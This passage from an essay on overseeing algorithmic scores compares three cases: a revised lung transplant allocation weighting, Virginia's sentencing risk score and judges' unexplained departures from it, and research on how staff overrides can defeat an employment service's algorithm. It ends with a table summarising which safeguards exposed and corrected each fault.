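The lung would have gone to the more urgent candidate under the earlier weights, but goes to the nearby one under the revised weights. The example leaves out the new distance scale, which could widen or narrow the difference.

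The revision took effect in May 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group that opposes it. The board invited public comments only after voting for the change, which expires after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces it. The foundation quotes the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, which argued that the network should have had rigorous evidence that the problem existed and that the remedy would work.

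Because the weights are public, people could object to specific numbers. One commenter on the proposal wanted more points for people who had donated an organ. Another wrote that the board had taken five points from biological disadvantage and given them to efficiency. The published table shows that this is wrong, since biological disadvantage lost only 0.83 points and the rest came from other parts of the score.

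It is harder to tell whether the revision does any harm. At the November committee meeting, an HRSA representative said data on its effects would be available in about two months. A representative of the national transplant registry warned that so few people die on the waiting list that a change in the death rate would be hard to detect quickly. If 20 deaths were normal over two months, chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 28, so two extra deaths would go unnoticed. The registry representative also said that people who wait longer may survive but be much sicker when they get a transplant, which the death rate would not show.

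### Risk scores in Virginia's courts

Virginia used a risk score to identify nonviolent felony offenders whom judges could safely give an alternative punishment. Lumbroso, whose decision records are meant to make an AI agent's choices testable, draws on a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac to present this as an example of oversight that failed to require reasons.

A judge saw the recommendation as a checked box on the cover sheet of the sentencing guidelines and had to look through the worksheets to find the score behind it. Judges normally had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the state widened the permitted range to include the recommendation, so a judge could follow or ignore it without explanation. An annual report counted both choices as compliance.

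Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave White defendants with the same risk score. To check whether Black defendants were riskier than their scores implied, they built an alternative score that included race, but the gap hardly changed when they used it.

The score itself produced a separate disparity. It did not use race, but it was ten percentage points less likely to classify Black defendants as low-risk than White defendants with the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. The score also counted youth against defendants, while judges tended to be more lenient towards the young. Studying only the formula or only the judges would therefore give a misleading picture of the sentences.

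The estimated change in racial disparities after the score was adopted was small and not statistically significant, so these results do not show that adopting it made disparities worse. They also do not establish why any individual judge gave a longer sentence. A judge might have known something relevant that was missing from the worksheet, or might have been prejudiced, and judges did not have to record a reason that an auditor could check.

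Lumbroso contrasts this with New Jersey, where a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must state the facts and legal conclusions behind the decision. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge had not explained how he estimated the amount he awarded. Lumbroso accepts that a similar rule might not have reduced the disparity in Virginia, since a judge can invent an acceptable reason after deciding. It would at least have let auditors compare judges' stated reasons across similar cases.

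He describes a response from Ge, Bastani and Bastani, who proposed a fairness standard for scores that allows for people following them selectively. A designer who knew how judges were likely to use a recommendation could adjust the score accordingly, but judges still would not have to explain how they used it.

### How much a few overrides can change

Virginia's judges were free to ignore the score in every case. Limiting how often people may overrule a machine reduces that freedom, but even a low limit can leave them with a lot of power. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the official who chooses an algorithm to achieve a public goal from the staff who review its recommendations. Their main example is an employment service that uses predictions about job seekers to decide who gets training.

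Suppose the service reviews 1,000 job seekers and wants to offer training to 40 single parents who would otherwise be unlikely to find work. If staff may change 5% of the recommendations, they can change 50, which is enough to refuse training to all 40 while leaving at least 95% of the algorithm's recommendations unchanged.

Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that an official who chooses an algorithm without considering how staff will override it can choose the wrong one, even when staff may change only a small share of its recommendations. They suggest choosing the algorithm that performs best under the worst overrides staff could make. This protects the official's goal against staff who do not share it, but the official may give up a better algorithm to guard against overrides that never happen.

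Staff can also undermine the official's goal by accident. Even if they could predict perfectly which job seekers will find work, they would not know from that whether the official wants to help a particular group improve its qualifications as well. Staff therefore need an explanation of both the algorithm and the official's criteria.

### Which safeguards worked

| | Health-care score | Lung score | Virginia risk score |
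|---|---|---|---|
| Intended criteria | Find the patients with the greatest health needs | Balance urgency, benefit, fair access and practicality | Divert low-risk offenders to alternative punishment |
| Evaluation function | Predicted cost | Published weighted score | Risk score behind a checked box |
| How people found the problem | Outside researchers compared scores with health records | The network compared outcomes by blood type | Outside researchers compared sentences at the same score |
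| Who could act | The manufacturer | The network's board | Those who set the guidelines, and each judge in individual cases |
| What followed | A new target did better in tests, and the company planned to release it | The network revised the scale within seven months, but a gap remained | Researchers proposed a new standard for scores |

Comparing outcomes between groups did the most to expose these problems, but the comparison had to use the right outcome. Checking the health-care score against cost would have made it appear to work, and Virginia counted a sentence as compliant whether the judge followed the recommendation or ignored it.

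Readable weights were more useful for correcting faults than for finding them. Anyone could read the lung score before its launch, but no one could tell from the weights alone how many type O candidates would get transplants, because that also depended on the supply of lungs, the other candidates and the hospitals. When the score was corrected, readable weights let the network know which scale to change and let critics see exactly how the later revision redistributed the points. The health-care company did not need readable weights because it could replace the target and keep the rest of the model, though it had to know what the target was.

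Correction depended most on whether someone already had the power to revise the score. The lung network had a committee, a board and a monitoring program in place when the blood-type problem emerged. Patients whom the health-care score underrated had to rely on researchers with unusually good access to data and on a manufacturer willing to cooperate.

But the same power let the network's board change the lung score against the advice of its own experts. The network could therefore revise its score quickly without agreeing on the criteria. The change may still have been right, since the board also had to make sure that organizations followed the list. The emergency measure's expiry date is a useful safeguard, because anyone who wants to keep the new weights will have to defend them again.

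Three cases are too few to show how often such corrections succeed. They are also unusual because researchers or officials documented them well, and they necessarily exclude any system whose faults nobody noticed. All three scores were simpler than a language model, which may apply many standards at once and have no single target that a developer can replace.

The comparisons also depended on existing records of race, blood type or health. A lender could likewise check whether its score treats people with hospital bills too harshly, but only if its files record what each debt was for.
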